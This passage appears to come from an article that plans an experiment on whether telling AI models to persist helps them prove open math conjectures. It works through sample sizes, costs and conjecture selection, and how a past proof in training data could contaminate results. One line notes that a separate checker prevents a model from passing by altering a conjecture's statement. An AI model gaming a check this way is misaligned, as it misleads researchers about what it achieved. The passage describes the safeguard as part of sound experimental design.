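The experiment has to be large because proofs are rare. Suppose the persistence instruction doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The standard formula for the number of runs in each condition is then:

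n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle part of the formula measures how much the results vary by chance at each success rate, and the divisor is the square of the difference between the rates. The formula gives about 200 runs each with and without the instruction.

Testing all three ingredients takes no more runs than testing one. Running each of the eight prompts 50 times gives 400 runs, and each ingredient is included in 200 of them. Fifty conjectures would be enough if each were tried once with every prompt, and every prompt would then be tested on the same mixture of easy and hard problems.

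Three tests at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a stricter standard would raise the number of runs needed to roughly 260 on each side. The effect of one ingredient might also depend on another. For example, orders to persist might help only when the model isn't already working as if a solution exists. Detecting a ten-point difference in the orders' effect between those two situations would take about 1,600 runs in total.

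Small effects are far more expensive to detect. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 12% one, roughly the gain that encouragement gave GPT-3.5 on reasoning tasks, takes about 3,800 runs per condition. At $50 a run, the two conditions could cost $380,000. An experiment of ordinary size could therefore show that praise doesn't double the success rate, but not that it has no effect.

### Choosing the conjectures

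Human referees couldn't easily check this many proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues needed 30 experts to judge 39 answers. If the conjectures are stated in Lean, a computer can check the proofs instead.

Adamczewski's collection of 492 integer-sequence conjectures is a good place to start. A model can pass by either proving or disproving a conjecture, so false conjectures are still usable. A separate, clean system checks the answer against its own copy of the statement, which stops a model from passing by changing the statement.

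The conjectures are also about the right difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them with up to $50 each, and Adamczewski expects the best current models to solve about 216 with $200 each. That would be about 69 of the 345 that Opus left unsolved, or 20%. At $200 a run, the 400 runs would cost at most $80,000. The researchers would have to exclude any conjecture whose solution appeared before the model's training ended, and block access to the internet.

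Most of these conjectures have received little attention, however, so they have no reputation for difficulty that a model could react to. If telling a model to persist helps mainly by countering the effect of such a reputation, this experiment would underestimate the benefit. Using only famous conjectures could result in every version of the prompt scoring zero, which would make it impossible to tell which wording is better. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures in the test based on Erdős's problems.

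A reasonable compromise is to include moderately well-known conjectures and, in half of the runs, truthfully tell the model how long they have been open. The researchers could then see whether a discouraging history makes the model stop earlier and whether the orders prevent this.

### Why the original conjecture no longer works

The cycle double cover conjecture is now a poor test for new models. OpenAI's proof has been public since July, along with its Lean code and several rewritten versions. A model trained on any of these might reproduce the argument, and researchers would then wrongly credit the prompt for the result.

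A model that has learned only that the conjecture was proved would also spoil the experiment. It would have this information whether or not the prompt said a proof exists, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of saying so. The model would also have less reason to give up. Even a vague memory that the proof is short and uses three-bit labels would remove most of the search.

OpenAI trained the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol before the proof existed, so with web access turned off, that version could still attempt the conjecture with and without the orders to persist. This would be the most direct test of what produced the original proof, although it wouldn't show whether the same wording helps with other problems. If each run took an hour with 64 agents, as The Decoder reported for the original, 200 runs would use up to 12,800 agent-hours for each version of the prompt.
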